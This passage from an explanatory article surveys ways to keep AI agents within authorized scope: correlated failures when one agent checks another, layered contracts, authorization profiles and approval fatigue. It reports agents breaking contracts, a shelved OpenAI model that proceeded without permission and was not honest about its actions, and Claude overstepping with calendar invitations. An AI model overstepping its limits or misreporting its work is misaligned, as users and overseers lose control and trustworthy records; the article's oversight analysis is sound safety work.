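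The newer paper tests whether agents fail independently, which matters if an operator uses one agent to check another. In 18,000 trial missions, one agent handed work to a second. When the two ran on the same model, both broke their contracts on 90% of the missions where at least one did. If each agent fails on 39% of missions, a rate the paper also reports for such agents, two independent agents would both fail on 15% of missions, but two agents with this much overlap would both fail on about 37%. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company brought no clear further improvement.

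An agent can also lose a rule during a task. Li, Ma and colleagues describe how an instruction not to delete files outside one folder might turn into "clean up irrelevant files" after an agent summarises its notes. They propose storing the rules outside the agent and checking every critical action against the current version. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) similarly lets several contracts share a separately versioned set of limits, called an "operating envelope". A company could then lower its refund limit in one place without rewriting the description of each agent's job.

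### Assumptions, guarantees and layers

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component needs from its surroundings and what it must do in return. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and it requires the agent to stay within the authorized limit. If the service supplies the wrong limit and the agent stays within it, engineers know to look for the fault in the service.

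Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of contracts. Each layer checks something that engineers can't know at an earlier stage. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

1. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan that leaves out the water or enters a room during rest hours.
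2. The operational layer checks current conditions. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so it blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still inside the ODD, so the robot may use it below a certain speed.
3. The functional layer enforces limits such as that speed while the robot is moving.

The operational layer also sets what the paper calls an autonomy envelope, which specifies how independently the robot may act, which actions and tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. The envelope covers much of what Cao and colleagues include in an authorization boundary, but it can change with conditions.

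The guarantees are probabilities that engineers can combine without assuming that the layers fail independently. If the layers meet their guarantees 99%, 98% and 97% of the time, the failure rates add up to 6%, so all three guarantees hold at least 94% of the time.

This position paper sketches an architecture that nobody has tested as a whole. The paper lists estimating the probabilities as an open problem, because the steps of an agent's run depend on one another. It also argues that any safe agent needs at least three layers. That is plausible for a robot, but less so for an email assistant, which has no moving parts for the functional layer to control. Still, it seems right that checking the plan isn't enough, since a room can close after the robot sets out.

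### Written authorization profiles

Companies also need a record of who approved what. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a separate Agent Capability and Authorization Profile for each workflow in which an agent is used. Its seven sections cover the agent's purpose, working context, authority, technical controls, test evidence, monitoring, and the people who signed it off.

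The authority section sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For the email agent, part of it might look like this:

| Action | Status | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read the contact record | Permitted | Access to that record only |
| Save a draft | Permitted | Access to the user's drafts folder |
| Send the email | Conditional | The user approves it first |
| Read another person's mailbox | Prohibited | No access |

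The last column matters most because the company doesn't have to rely on the agent's judgement about the manager's mailbox if the agent has no access to it. The playbook requires a technical control for every limit on the agent's authority. It also requires new evidence and approval before anyone extends the agent's powers.

It also requires that when one agent calls another, the second do only what both profiles allow. If the first may read contacts and calendars, and the second may read calendars and send email, the second may only read calendars when it works for the first. Otherwise an agent could get around its own limits by delegating.

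Conditional actions need an approver, and people review requests poorly when there are too many. At one minute each, 500 approvals a day would take more than eight hours. The World Economic Forum warns that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals, and recommends saving human review for actions with serious consequences. Automatic rules can handle some of the rest.

The playbook is based on workshops and interviews, and is presented as an early contribution towards a standard. It is a sensible checklist, but a controlled trial would be needed to show whether agents with such a profile cross fewer boundaries than agents without one.

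### A model that OpenAI didn't release

A developer can also make respect for scope a condition for releasing a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization" because it would proceed without asking the user for permission and sometimes use outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

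Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work to users. The model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope, which fits the benchmark results, where the models that completed the most tasks also crossed the most boundaries.

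Overstepping a boundary is worse when the agent's reports are also unreliable. If an agent oversteps but reports it, as Claude did with the calendar invitations, the user can at least cancel the meeting. An operator who can't rely on the agent's reports needs a separate record of its actions, made by the tools it uses, to find out whether it stayed within its boundary.
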